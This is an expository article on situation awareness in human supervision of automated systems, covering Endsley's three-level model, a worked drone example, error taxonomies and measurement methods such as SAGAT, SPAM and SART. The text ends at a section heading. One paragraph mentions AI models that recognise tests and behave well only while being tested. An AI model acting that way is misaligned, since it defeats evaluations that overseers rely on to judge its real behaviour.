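# Situation awareness and human-autonomy teaming in the oversight of automated systems

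## Supervising automated systems, and where situation awareness came from

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's up-to-date knowledge of what is present in the situation they are working in, what it means for their goals, and what will happen next. The term comes from military aviation. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, took it up in the late 1980s to explain why people in charge of aircraft, power plants and other automated systems sometimes miss a failure that their own instruments show. They have also used it to design displays and procedures, expecting that a supervisor who understands the situation will step in sooner and do the right thing. Researchers later applied the idea to human-autonomy teaming (HAT), in which people and automated agents work interdependently towards a shared goal and the agent has its own role. Some work on AI also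 uses it, now that laws and safety frameworks call for people to watch over AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong.

### The supervisor's job

Engineers call this work supervisory control. The machine carries out the task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the name to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan had drawn this comparison by 1967, so *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) dates the concept about a decade too late when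 it credits a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank.

Automation changes what a pilot does when an airliner descends to a lower altitude. A pilot flying by hand lowers the nose, reduces thrust, watches the airspeed and altimeter, and keeps correcting until the aircraft levels off. A pilot using automation selects a target altitude and speed, engages a mode, and watches. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, and the autopilot pitches the nose up or down by moving the elevators on the tail.

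Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2 — Automation* (2000) explains that the autopilot and autothrottle share the work differently depending on the mode. If the autothrottle keeps the engines at a fixed thrust or at idle, the autopilot holds the airspeed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. If the autothrottle holds the airspeed, the autopilot can hold an altitude, a rate of descent, or the glideslope, which is the radio beam that leads down to the runway. Either device may therefore be holding the airspeed when the airspeed indicator shows a steady number. A pilot flying by hand knows how the speed is being held because they are holding it, but a pilot supervising the descent has to find out from the displays and understand the system well enough to know what that implies for the next few minutes.

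Automation also benefits pilots by relieving them of routine flying. The Foundation names this relief as a design objective of these systems because it gives pilots time to solve problems or build situational awareness (SA). By that reasoning, automation should improve a pilot's grasp of the flight. Whether it does must be tested by experiment, and much of the research on SA exists because the answer turned out to be less simple than the design objective suggests.

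Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience. In the descent, the pilot plans when to start down, enters the targets, watches the aircraft follow them and perhaps adjusts the speed, disconnects the autopilot if it does something unwanted, and remembers the episode next time. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate quickly, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and what the supervisor learns affects planning only over long intervals. The work comes in bursts and involves more thinking than manual work. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists six steps because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening. This distinction is useful because a supervisor can be ready to use the right control and still not know what has gone wrong.

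In 1984, the reason given for keeping a person in the system was that people handled non-routine circumstances far better than any computer, partly because engineers could not write equations defining good control in those circumstances. In a nuclear power plant of the time, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards for extreme abnormalities, while operators took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures themselves. Sheridan's essay goes further and claims that automation "has not replaced people and never will". He wrote it when AI for language translation and medical diagnosis was still considered a disappointment, and his confidence now looks misplaced. His account of what supervisors do does not depend on that prediction, and it applies for as long as people supervise automated systems.

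### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation, in Sheridan's broad sense, covers everything that machines and computers do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it directly. Thermostats and autopilots both count. Autonomy is a narrower term for how far a system can respond to new information without waiting for a person. It comes in degrees, so an aircraft that can hold its altitude for hours without help may still be unable to choose where to land.

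The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller senses the state of something, compares it with a goal, acts, and senses again to check the result. Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control strictly as an arrangement in which the computer closes this loop itself, with only blanket authorisation and occasional adjustment from the supervisor. They also allow a broader sense, in which the computer only condenses data into a display, or expands a command into detailed actions without checking the result. They note that in both cases the supervisor sees and acts through the computer, and so may be unable to tell whether it is correcting its own errors or carrying out instructions without checking the results.

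Writers on oversight say a person is *in the loop* when the system cannot proceed until that person acts or approves, and *on the loop* when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and may intervene. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. This operator is on the loop, but would be in the loop if the doors waited for a command before closing. An airliner's crew can be in both positions within a minute, on the loop while the autopilot holds altitude and in the loop when a flight computer proposes a new route that they must accept.

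Both terms describe a person's authority over a system, which does not guarantee that the person understands it. Someone who must approve every step can do so without understanding any of them, while an observer with no approval role may understand the system very well. Requiring a person in the loop therefore does not ensure that the person will know enough to refuse a step.

According to Sheridan and Hennessy, a basic property of such systems is that they are too complex, and act too much on their own, for one person to be aware of everything that happens in them. One supervisor working through one computer may also direct many low-level controllers, each performing its own task. Activity at one level of this hierarchy is hard to see from the others. This is efficient in normal operation because it spares the supervisor the detail, but when something breaks, the supervisor suddenly needs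 that detail and has trouble working out what state the system is in.

Their remedy was a system that would give the supervisor exactly the information a particular decision needs, in the most understandable form. It would also draw attention to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out the likely results of each. This specification is sensible but incomplete, because designers must first establish what information each decision needs. Researchers on situation awareness took up that task.

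### From pilots' talk to a research construct

Military aircrews recognised the importance of situation awareness long before psychologists studied it. Mica Endsley, then at Texas Tech University, cites a history that dates this recognition to the First World War in her chapter on theory for Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994). Air traffic controllers say that a colleague who can no longer keep the traffic in mind has "lost the bubble". In the same volume, Lloyd Hitchcock, a consultant who worked on air traffic control, doubted that controllers ever lose the picture completely. He argued that a wrong picture of the situation causes far more trouble than no picture, and a wrong picture is harder to catch because the person who holds it feels well informed.

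The phrase entered research partly because cockpit designers were producing new displays and had no way of telling whether the displays helped pilots keep track of a fast-changing fight. In *A Theory of Situation Assessment*, a 1988 conference paper, the Air Force researcher Fracker argued that measuring SA first required a theory of it, and defined SA as the pilot's knowledge about a zone of interest at a given level of abstraction. In the proceedings of the same Human Factors Society meeting, Endsley defined SA as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Richard Pew, a psychologist at the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, adopted her definition and pointed out that, unlike definitions tied to pilots and airspace, it also fits systems that do not move, such as a nuclear power plant.

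Military interest grew quickly. In October 1989 NATO's Advisory Group for Aerospace Research and Development (AGARD) held a symposium in Copenhagen and published the papers as *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*. In 1991 the chief of staff of the US Air Force asked what situation awareness was, whether anyone could measure it objectively, and whether pilots learned it or had it as a basic ability, but he got no settled answer. Specialists who met in Orlando in February 1993 had a collection of definitions to choose from, including "knowledge", "skill" and "sixth sense". Gilson and colleagues, who edited the proceedings, remarked that the term often seemed to mean something different to almost everyone, and declined to add their own definition. They recorded agreement that the subject was worth pursuing because of accidents such as the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, which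 descended into the Florida Everglades in 1972 while its crew dealt with a faulty indicator light.

Endsley's case for treating SA as separate from decision making rested partly on another of these accidents. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The ship's officers believed that a hostile aircraft was approaching. Endsley argued that the error was in this belief and that, given the belief, the officers followed the intended course of action, which was to warn the aircraft off and fire if it ignored the warning. She added that most theories of decision making came from static problems, such as choosing an apartment, in which the facts don't change during the decision. A pilot or plant operator makes many decisions in a short time, each depending on a situation that has changed since the last.

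Some of her colleagues thought the concept added little. The psychologist John Flach compared it to the emperor's new clothes. He argued that there was probably no general ability called SA, and that researchers who invoked it were really interested in good performance. His objection is strong when people infer poor awareness from a bad outcome and then use it to explain that outcome, which is easy to do with accident reports. Pew took a middle position. He thought that nobody could define SA apart from the requirements of a specific situation, but that some skills in attaining it might carry over to others. He also distinguished the process of finding out, which he called situational assessment, from the resulting knowledge. Researchers can use this distinction to answer Flach, because they can in principle test what people know before anything goes wrong and then see whether that knowledge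 predicts how they perform.

Situation awareness (SA) was linked to automation from the start. Pew told the Orlando meeting that interest in SA was high because automation was "alleged to be taking it away". Endsley, citing her 1987 work, wrote that automating a system would not remove the operators' need for SA and might increase it. Operators who no longer work actively with the information may be less likely to keep track of it, and they then have trouble monitoring the process and taking over.

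Sources often get the dates in this history wrong. The formal definition dates from 1988, and Pew was already quoting it in 1993, but IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, an introductory page from the engineers' professional association, credits it to a paper that Endsley published in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. That paper presented the full theory, an earlier version of which had appeared in the Orlando proceedings. The model is also sometimes dated to 1999, when two works extended the theory. Endsley applied it to aviation in a handbook chapter, and Endsley and David Kaber published an experiment on levels of automation, which are different ways of dividing a task between person and machine.

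### The other "situational awareness"

In AI research, "situational awareness" instead means an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including that it is a language model, how its developers trained it, and whether it is currently in a test or in real use. Human factors researchers worry about supervisors having too little SA, whereas the concern in AI research is that a model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, which would make the test a poor guide to its later behaviour. Human factors writers use both "situation" and "situational", so the wording doesn't show which meaning is intended. From here on, SA means the human supervisor's situation awareness.

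Pew proposed judging whether a crew knows enough by comparing three quantities. The ideal is what experts, working at leisure or after the event, would say the situation called for. The obtainable ideal is the part of this that well-designed equipment could supply and a human mind could take in. Actual SA is what the crew actually knew. Pew thought it unfair to judge a crew against information they had no practical way of getting. Distinguishing the ideal from the obtainable ideal also separates a failure of the supervisor from a failure of the equipment. For any automated system, we still need to establish what its supervisor must know and whether designers can build the automation so that the supervisor knows it.

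## The three levels of situation awareness

Endsley's definition of SA has three levels. Level 1 is perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", Level 2 is comprehension of their meaning, and Level 3 is projection of their status in the near future. This is still the usual definition. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* after finding 2,860 empirical studies published between 1975 and 2024. Driving (600) and health care (572) were each the subject of more studies than aviation (428).

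The wording is abstract because it has to fit all these settings. The "elements" are whatever matters for the job, such as an aircraft's altitude or a patient's blood pressure, and the "volume of time and space" is the region and period in which they matter. An element has meaning only in relation to the person's goals.

### One supervisor and three drones

Suppose a supervisor at a field station watches three autonomous drones photograph pylons along a valley. The supervisor can reroute any drone or order it to land. Drone B has just photographed its last pylon, 8.4 km east of the landing pad. The display shows its battery at 40% and a wind of 6 metres per second from the west. A supervisor who has read these figures correctly has Level 1 SA. The charge looks sufficient, since in still air the drone would use less than 25% to get back.

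Level 2 requires the supervisor to combine the readings with knowledge of the drone and the goal of getting it home. Drone B flies at 12 metres per second through the air, so against this wind it covers only 6 metres per second over the ground, or 360 metres a minute. The flight home will take more than 23 minutes, but the battery drains by 2% a minute and will last only 20. Drone B can therefore no longer get home on its planned route, although no single reading shows this. If the drone were 2 km away, the same two readings would be no cause for concern.

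At Level 3 the supervisor foresees what will happen. In 20 minutes drone B will have flown 7.2 km and will come down in a reservoir, 1.2 km short of the pad. The supervisor also knows how much time is left to act. *Situation awareness*, an introductory page from Human Factors 101, counts this knowledge as part of SA. A longer route of 10 km runs behind a ridge, where the headwind is only 2 metres per second. Drone B could get home that way in under 17 minutes, with little more than three minutes of battery to spare.

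The border between Level 2 (comprehension) and Level 3 (projection) is blurry. An operator who understands that a drone cannot get home already knows something about its future. Comprehension usually means understanding what the present state implies for the goal, while projection means predicting how events will unfold, including when and where.

Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, singled out Level 3 as both important and difficult. It is difficult partly because small errors grow when people project them forward, as the example shows. If the wind is 7 metres per second instead of 6, drone B will come down 2.4 km short of the pad, twice the distance the supervisor expected. A supervisor who makes this mistake has read the display almost perfectly and is right that the drone cannot get home, but will send the recovery team to the wrong place.

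### Attention, memory and mental models

Nobody watching three drones has time to do this arithmetic for each one every minute. Endsley's 1995 paper in *Human Factors* used existing psychological research on attention and memory to explain how people still reach all three levels, and why they sometimes fail.

People can attend closely to only a few things at once. While the supervisor studies drone B, she does not see the readings for A and C change. People also have a small working memory, the store that holds what they are thinking about and loses it within seconds unless they keep rehearsing it. Three drones with five readings each exceed its capacity. People also need working memory to combine the readings and project what will happen next, so a beginner struggling to remember drone A's position has little capacity left to work out how the wind will affect drone B.

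Long-term memory relieves both limits. An experienced supervisor has a mental model of the drones, a lasting knowledge of how distance, wind and battery affect one another. The supervisor also has schemata, which in Endsley's account are stored patterns of the system's typical states. One such pattern might be "flew out with the wind behind it, now at the far end with less than half its battery". A supervisor who sees a few features of this pattern recognises the rest and knows that drones in this state do not get back. This recognition replaces the calculation and provides Level 2 and much of Level 3 in one step. The mental model also guides attention, because a person who knows that wind matters will look at the wind reading.

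The mental model is general knowledge that the supervisor carries from one flight to the next, whereas SA is knowledge of the current flight at this moment. People hold some of their SA in long-term memory as well as in working memory, and Wickens related this division to how fast the information changes. The supervisor can learn the position of the reservoir once, but has to keep updating the position of drone B.

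Mental models also let people fill gaps in their information. If the radio link drops for three minutes, the supervisor can assume that drone B's battery has gone from 40% to about 34%, because that is how fast it normally drains. Endsley calls such assumed figures default values. They are often right, and without them people would struggle to act on incomplete information. But on a cold day, when batteries drain faster, the assumed figure is too high, and the supervisor feels as sure of it as of an actual reading.

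Two kinds of processing direct a person's attention. In goal-driven processing, people look for the information that their current goal requires, so a supervisor who wants all three drones home before dark compares their battery levels. In data-driven processing, something in the surroundings catches their attention and may change the goal, as when a low-battery alarm makes the supervisor stop checking photographs. Endsley argued that people need to alternate between the two, because someone who only reacts to alarms never builds an overall picture, while someone who pursues a single goal can miss everything else, as the crew of Eastern flight 401 did when they focused on an indicator light.

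Practice also reduces the attention a task needs, an effect psychologists call automaticity. (The term describes skilled people and has nothing to do with automation.) A skilled driver changes gear without thinking about it and can attend to the road. But people who act automatically take in little of what they are doing and are slow to notice when something about it has changed. Suppose the software asks the supervisor at every pylon to confirm that the drone should continue. By the fiftieth pylon, the supervisor taps "yes" without reading the battery figure beside the button. This works well as long as "yes" is the right answer. If asked for the battery level straight afterwards, the supervisor might not know it, despite having performed faultlessly so far.

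### Awareness, decision and performance

Endsley kept SA separate from the decision that follows it and from how well things turn out. Two more flights show why.

On one of them, the supervisor correctly works out that drone B will come down in the reservoir and that the route behind the ridge would bring it home. But the operating manual requires a manager's approval for any change of route, and the manager is not answering the phone. The supervisor follows the manual and the company loses the drone. The decision was bad, but the supervisor's SA was sound at every level. A better display would not have saved the drone, so the company should rewrite the manual instead.

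On the other, the supervisor has not noticed the wind and thinks that 40% is plenty. Drone B's photographs are blurred, so the supervisor recalls it from 5 km out to have the lens cleaned. It lands with about 12% of its battery left. The supervisor had poor SA but made the right decision, for a reason unrelated to the danger. An inspector with only the flight log would rate this supervisor above the one who fully understood the situation.

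In Endsley's account, good SA makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it, because performance also depends on luck, training, procedures and the available options. In the *Vincennes* case, as she described it, the crew misunderstood the situation and then acted in line with that misunderstanding.

Situation awareness (SA) is harder to separate from decision and action in practice than in theory. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that experienced ones often recognised a situation as a familiar type and at once knew a workable response, without comparing alternatives. In such cases, it may be hard to tell when understanding ends and deciding begins. Wickens, who strongly endorsed the concept of SA, still listed its distinction from decision and action among the points that needed discussion. The distinction is useful even when the boundary can't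 be observed, because someone who misreads a situation needs different help from someone who has no good options.

### Where awareness fails

Endsley turned the three levels into a taxonomy of errors, so that analysts reading an accident report could record the level at which a person's situation awareness had failed. Researchers outside aviation have used it too. The categories below are taken from *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, which applied them to reports of critical incidents in hospitals. The drone examples are invented.

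| Level | Error | Example with the drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available | The radio link drops and the screen shows no battery reading |
| 1 | Data hard to detect | Glare on the screen hides the wind reading |
| 1 | Failure to monitor | The reading is in plain view, but the supervisor is busy with drone C |
| 1 | Misperception | The supervisor takes drone C's battery figure for drone B's |
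| 1 | Memory loss | The supervisor read the wind speed, then forgot it |
| 2 | No mental model, or an incomplete one | A new supervisor does not know how much a headwind slows the drone |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | The supervisor thinks of drone B as an older, faster type |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | The supervisor assumes normal battery drain on a cold day |
| 3 | No mental model, or an incomplete one | The supervisor knows drone B will not get home but cannot tell where it will come down |
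| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | The supervisor assumes the wind will hold steady while a storm approaches |

Level 1 covers a wide range of failures. Data may never reach the screen because the equipment failed or someone did not pass the information on. The supervisor may also be looking elsewhere when the data is in plain view, perhaps because of workload or habit. Memory loss is also included, though it fits less well because the person did perceive the information at first.

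Endsley applied the taxonomy to official investigations of major airline accidents in the United States between 1989 and 1992. Human error played a substantial part in 71% of the accidents, and 88% of that group involved a problem with SA. People sometimes misquote the 88% as a share of all accidents, but that share is about 62%. Endsley identified 32 separate SA errors in these accidents, of which 23 were at Level 1, seven at Level 2 and two at Level 3.

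*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, reprints Endsley's findings on individual accidents. In one, a crew took off with the flaps and slats wrongly set and crashed. Endsley recorded a failure under task load for the first officer and, for the captain, missing data because an automatic system had failed. In another, she found that a controller let an aircraft land on an occupied runway after forgetting something under load and having trouble detecting the problem. For an airliner that ran out of fuel, she found errors at all three levels, spread over the crew and a controller: data was missing, someone failed to see the significance of the facts, and someone failed to project how much time was left.

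Accidents are rare, so Debra Jones and Endsley also examined less serious incidents. They used 143 reports, dating from January 1986 to May 1992, from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and to which pilots and controllers contribute voluntarily. In their 1996 article, they classified 76% of the SA errors as Level 1, 20% as Level 2 and 3% as Level 3. Failure to monitor available information was the largest single category, with about 35% of all the errors. Gawron reports that Jones and Endsley found distraction by another task to be the most common reason for this failure. Other reasons included lapses of vigilance and over-reliance on automation.

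Endsley's 1999 handbook chapter gives somewhat different figures for the same research. It attributes 11.6% of errors to missing data, 11.6% to data that was hard to detect, 37.2% to a failure to observe, 8.7% to misperception and 11.1% to forgetting. These add up to about 80%, whereas a later paper by Endsley gives 76% for Level 1. The gap is too large to come from rounding, so Jones and Endsley must have counted or classified the errors differently at different times. The chapter may repeat the earlier results they presented at a conference in 1995. The 76% figure is safer to quote because it agrees with the full journal article.

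Roughly three quarters of the SA errors in both the accidents and the incidents occurred at Level 1. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Endsley designed the taxonomy and took part in both studies. The voluntary reports are also biased, because people can report only the lapses they later noticed, so the reports show what kinds of error occur but not how often pilots make them.

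The 88% figure needs more caution than the split between levels, because nothing in the definition of SA required the split to come out as it did. Analysts classified these errors knowing how each flight had ended, and a crew that flies into a mountain has almost by definition failed to know something. This is a form of Flach's objection that the whole concept of SA is circular. Other studies that count how often SA appears in accident files have the same weakness. SA Technologies cites a 1991 review of 175 military aviation mishaps in which SA was the leading causal factor. Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware* describes a November 2024 study of helicopter air ambulances in which researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration coded 155 reports of accidents and serious incidents and found SA cited more often than any other human factor.

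Despite this split, people may still find comprehension and projection difficult. A supervisor who never saw the wind reading could not misunderstand it, so an early failure can hide a weakness at the higher levels. Projection errors are also hard to find in written reports, which usually record what a crew did but seldom what they expected to happen next.

### Do the levels come in order?

Critics have long objected that the model describes the mind as a pipeline, in which people take in raw data at Level 1, work it into an understanding at Level 2, and produce a forecast at Level 3. They call this static and linear, and say it treats the environment as just another input. They argue that what people already understand decides where they look and what they see, so people do not collect neutral data first and interpret it afterwards. Some critics prefer to start from the continuous cycle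 of perceiving and acting. Fang and colleagues quote a definition from that tradition, in which SA is an "adaptive, externally directed consciousness".

Endsley reviewed the criticisms in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) and concluded that they rested on misreadings of her model. She replied that the levels ascend in the sense that someone who understands the situation has better SA than someone who has only read the figures, and someone who can also project what will happen next has better SA still. But the levels need not occur in order. Human Factors 101 explains the model in the same way, and Wickens agreed with Endsley about the fallacies she identified.

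In the drone example, the higher levels of SA can also shape the lower ones. A supervisor who read the forecast that morning expects the wind to rise at two o'clock, and so checks drone B's battery at five minutes to two. Here a projection led to a perception. If the radio link drops and the supervisor assumes that the battery is at 34%, the supervisor is using an understanding of the drone to fill in a missing reading.

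The reply is convincing as an account of what Endsley proposed. Her 1995 paper already included goal-driven processing, default values and a feedback loop from action to the environment, none of which fits a one-way pipeline. But her critics' reading also has a basis, because the definition runs from perception to comprehension of what was perceived and then to projection of the same things, and the standard diagram places the levels in a row that leads to decision and action. Comprehension depends on perception in that there must be something to comprehend, but this dependence concerns what the knowledge is about and doesn't settle which part of it a person acquired first.

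Endsley's reply also affects how to read her error counts, because if expectations guide perception, some of the errors that analysts filed under Level 1 began at a higher level. Suppose the supervisor never checks the wind reading because the morning was calm and the afternoon seemed certain to be the same. An analyst would record a Level 1 failure to monitor, although the cause was a false projection. A larger or brighter display might not help, because the supervisor believes there is nothing to look for. The finding that three quarters of errors occur at Level 1 therefore shows where the failures became visible, and designers who respond by improving the display may be treating the wrong part of the problem.

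## Finding out what a supervisor needs to know, and measuring whether they know it

After a crash, investigators can seldom tell whether a supervisor never looked at the wind reading or looked and misunderstood it. Researchers get better evidence by questioning supervisors while they work. To decide what to ask, they must first work out what the job requires a supervisor to know. Endsley developed a method for working this out and another for testing supervisors during the work. Both are widely used, though some critics doubt the tests and others doubt that situation awareness explains anything.

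### Working back from a decision

Goal-directed task analysis (GDTA) is a way of interviewing people about a job to list the knowledge it requires. Endsley published such a list for fighter pilots in 1993. According to the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), researchers have since used similar methods in many fields, including military command and control.

The analyst starts by asking experienced people what they are trying to achieve, rather than which screens they read or which buttons they press. A list based on their current equipment would leave out any information they need that the equipment fails to provide. The analyst arranges the goals in a hierarchy, with the overall goal at the top, and writes under each subgoal the decisions needed to achieve it, phrased as questions. For each question, the analyst then asks what someone would have to know to answer it,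 and sorts the replies into the three levels of SA.

The supervisor of the three drones might have the overall goal of photographing every pylon without losing a drone or hurting anyone. One subgoal is to bring each drone back safely. That subgoal involves decisions such as whether drone B, at the far end of the valley, should land early or fly home, and by which route.

| Level | What the supervisor needs to know to choose a route for drone B |
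|---|---|
| 3 | The charge left on arrival by each route; where the drone will come down if the battery runs out; how long the supervisor can wait before no route will get it home |
| 2 | The drone's speed over the ground on each route; whether the remaining flying time is enough for each; which safe landing places are within reach |
| 1 | Battery charge and rate of drain; the drone's position; the length of each route; the wind on each route; the location of open ground and water |

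The table starts with Level 3 because the analyst works backwards from the decision. The supervisor needs the wind speed only to work out the ground speed, and needs the ground speed only to predict the charge on arrival.

Even this small analysis reveals two faults in the display. It gave only one wind reading, although the choice depends on the wind in two places, and it gave no deadline. The route behind the ridge leaves so little spare battery that a supervisor who lets drone B hover while deciding has only about three minutes to choose that route. A designer who started from the existing screen would have had no reason to calculate this limit.

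Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, recommend the method for testing military equipment but warn that it takes a great deal of time and effort. It also depends on what experts can put into words, and they may leave out what they do without thinking. The finished list is closer to Pew's ideal than to his obtainable ideal, so it is more useful for guiding designers than for judging supervisors.

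### Three ways of asking

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. People do their job in a simulator, and at random moments the researchers freeze the simulation and blank the displays. They ask questions drawn from the task analysis, such as how much charge drone B has left or whether it can get home. The computer records the true state at each freeze, so the researchers can mark each answer right or wrong. The random timing stops people from preparing for the questions.

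One main criticism of this procedure is that answering with the screens blank tests memory. A supervisor who checks the battery reading whenever it matters may see no reason to memorise it, and SAGAT would count that as a gap in SA. The other is that the interruptions may change the behaviour being studied, for instance by making people rehearse figures they expect to be asked about. Endsley tested both points in two studies published in 1995, and reported that the freezes did not disturb normal behaviour and that memory limits did not spoil the answers. The memory result gives weaker support for using SAGAT with beginners, who rely more on working memory than experienced people do.

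Francis Durso and colleagues proposed an alternative in 1995. In their Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the displays stay on. A signal alerts the supervisor that a question is waiting, and the supervisor accepts it when the workload allows. The researchers time how long the supervisor takes to answer correctly. A supervisor who already knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to find it replies a little later, and one who has lost track has to search. SPAM therefore also measures whether supervisors know where to find information, which is reasonable because a supervisor at work can look at the screen.

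However, a question about the wind may remind the supervisor to check it, so asking can correct the lapse in SA that the question was meant to detect. And if supervisors accept questions only in quiet moments, researchers learn least about the busy ones, when SA is most likely to suffer.

The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which the British psychologist Richard Taylor developed for aircrew, asks people to rate themselves after the task. Its items fall under three headings: how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention the person had to give, and how well the person understood what was happening. In the usual scoring,

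SART score = understanding − (demand − supply).

If a supervisor rates understanding at 5 out of 7, supply at 5 and demand at 3, the SART score is 5 − (3 − 5) = 7. If demand rises to 6 on a windier day and the other two ratings stay the same, the score drops to 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. The measure of SA has fallen although the supervisor reports understanding the situation as well as before. This is why critics say that SART largely measures workload.

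Workload and SA affect each other. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that SA fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, a job much like the drone supervisor's. But a designer needs to measure the two separately to find out whether a new display improves SA or only reduces workload.

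A deeper problem with self-rating is that people cannot report what they have missed. A supervisor who has not noticed the headwind may rate their understanding higher than a colleague who has noticed it and is still working out what to do. Self-ratings are still useful because a supervisor's confidence affects how often they check the instruments and whether they ask for help. Researchers can also compare confidence with accuracy to find people who are confident but wrong, the state Hitchcock considered most dangerous in air traffic control.

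Researchers can also measure what a supervisor knows without asking questions. An expert can watch and rate the supervisor, software can time the response to a planted fault, and an eye tracker can record where the supervisor looks. These methods don't interrupt the work, but the researcher has to infer knowledge from behaviour. For example, an eye tracker can show that a supervisor looked at the wind reading, but not whether they took it in.

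### Comparing two displays

A small SAGAT study with invented numbers shows why researchers score the levels separately. Twenty supervisors each complete one simulated session with display X and one with display Y, and half of them start with X. Display X shows charge, position and wind as figures. Display Y shows the same figures and also shades the part of the map that each drone can still reach. The researchers freeze each session four times. At each freeze, they ask one question per level, with four possible answers, which gives 80 answers per level for each display.

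| Level | Question | Correct with display X | Correct with display Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In which of four ranges is drone B's charge? | 68 (85%) | 67 (84%) |
| 2 | Which drone, if any, cannot get home on its planned route? | 52 (65%) | 64 (80%) |
| 3 | How long, in one of four ranges, until no route will get drone B home? | 28 (35%) | 60 (75%) |

The supervisors read the charge equally well from both displays, so a researcher who tested only Level 1 would have concluded that the shading made no difference. At Level 3, the percentages understate the difference, because a supervisor who guesses among four answers will be right a quarter of the time. If a share *k* of the answers comes from people who know and the rest are guesses, the proportion correct is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75. On this estimate, supervisors knew the deadline about 13% of the time with display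 X and 67% of the time with display Y.

The flight logs might not have shown this. If no drone ran low on battery during the sessions, every drone returned whichever display the supervisor used, and supervisors who could not have told when to act did as well as those who could.

The 80 answers come from only 20 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the researchers should compare each supervisor's score on X with their score on Y instead of treating every answer as independent evidence. A designer can unintentionally bias the result by asking only about things that the new display shows. The best protection is to draw the questions from a task analysis completed before anyone designed display Y.

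Endsley made a comparison of this kind in her early work with SAGAT. In 1988 she tested an old and a new set of aircraft electronics and found that upgrades to the targeting system helped the operators find enemy aircraft. Green and colleagues recommend the same design, with the older system as the baseline, for any military system meant to improve SA.

They also report that the armed forces seldom do this. In operational testing, the last trials before a system enters service, evaluators mostly rely on surveys because they cannot freeze a field exercise. Salmon and colleagues had earlier reviewed the available techniques in *Situation awareness measurement* and concluded that none was yet valid and reliable for military command and control.

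Green and colleagues suggest scoring reports that soldiers already send. Commanders specify in advance what they most need to know about the enemy and the terrain, and evaluators could check the soldiers' replies against the true situation and score them for accuracy, completeness and speed. The drone company could do the same with the supervisor's routine messages to the manager. Nobody has yet validated the idea, and it would work only where the evaluators know the true situation.

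### What the reviews of these measures found

Endsley has published two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In the first, published in 2020, Endsley compared people's ratings of their own SA with objective tests and concluded that the two diverge. In particular, SART scores did not predict scores on tests such as SAGAT. Asking supervisors whether they feel well informed therefore does not measure what they know.

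The second review, in 2021, covered 243 studies and compared SAGAT with SPAM. The two methods predicted performance equally well. The review also identified 47 studies, in various fields, in which SA predicted performance. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many studies looked for the link and didn't find it. It can't be read as 47 out of 243, because some of the 243 studies addressed other questions, such as whether a measure responds to a change of display.

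Other researchers objected that the 2021 review used statistical significance to select and score results, which largely determines the answer in advance. Suppose the true correlation between SA and performance is 0.2 and many teams each test 20 people. With so few participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant by the usual standard. A reviewer who keeps only the significant positive results will find an average of at least 0.44, more than twice the true figure, however many studies there are.

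Endsley also invented SAGAT, one of the methods under review. SA Technologies, the company she founded, lists her as the sole author of both meta-analyses, and both reported favorable results for SAGAT. Readers therefore have good reason to look for confirmation from other researchers. Her authorship does not prove bias, since few people know the literature better.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well. They found that SART predicted it only weakly, and that a self-rating scale for infantry, which asks soldiers about each of the three levels of situation awareness, did not predict it at all. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brought together 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 tools. Most of the tools had little evidence behind them. Methods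 that question people had more, and SAGAT had the most, though there were concerns about how practical it is to use. Because this review of reviews depends on choices that earlier reviewers made, it is only partly independent of their work.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, found a moderate positive association between SA and performance. By a common convention, "moderate" means a correlation of around 0.3, in which case SA would account for about 9% of the variation in performance. This agrees with Endsley's view that good SA makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It gives little support to the idea that SA is the main difference between good and bad supervisors.

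The association does not establish cause either. Experienced supervisors may both know more and handle the controls better, so the two could go together even if the knowledge had no effect. Experiments can control for differences between people by assigning them to displays at random, but a better display might still speed up the right response directly, without improving the person's understanding.

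### The charge of circularity

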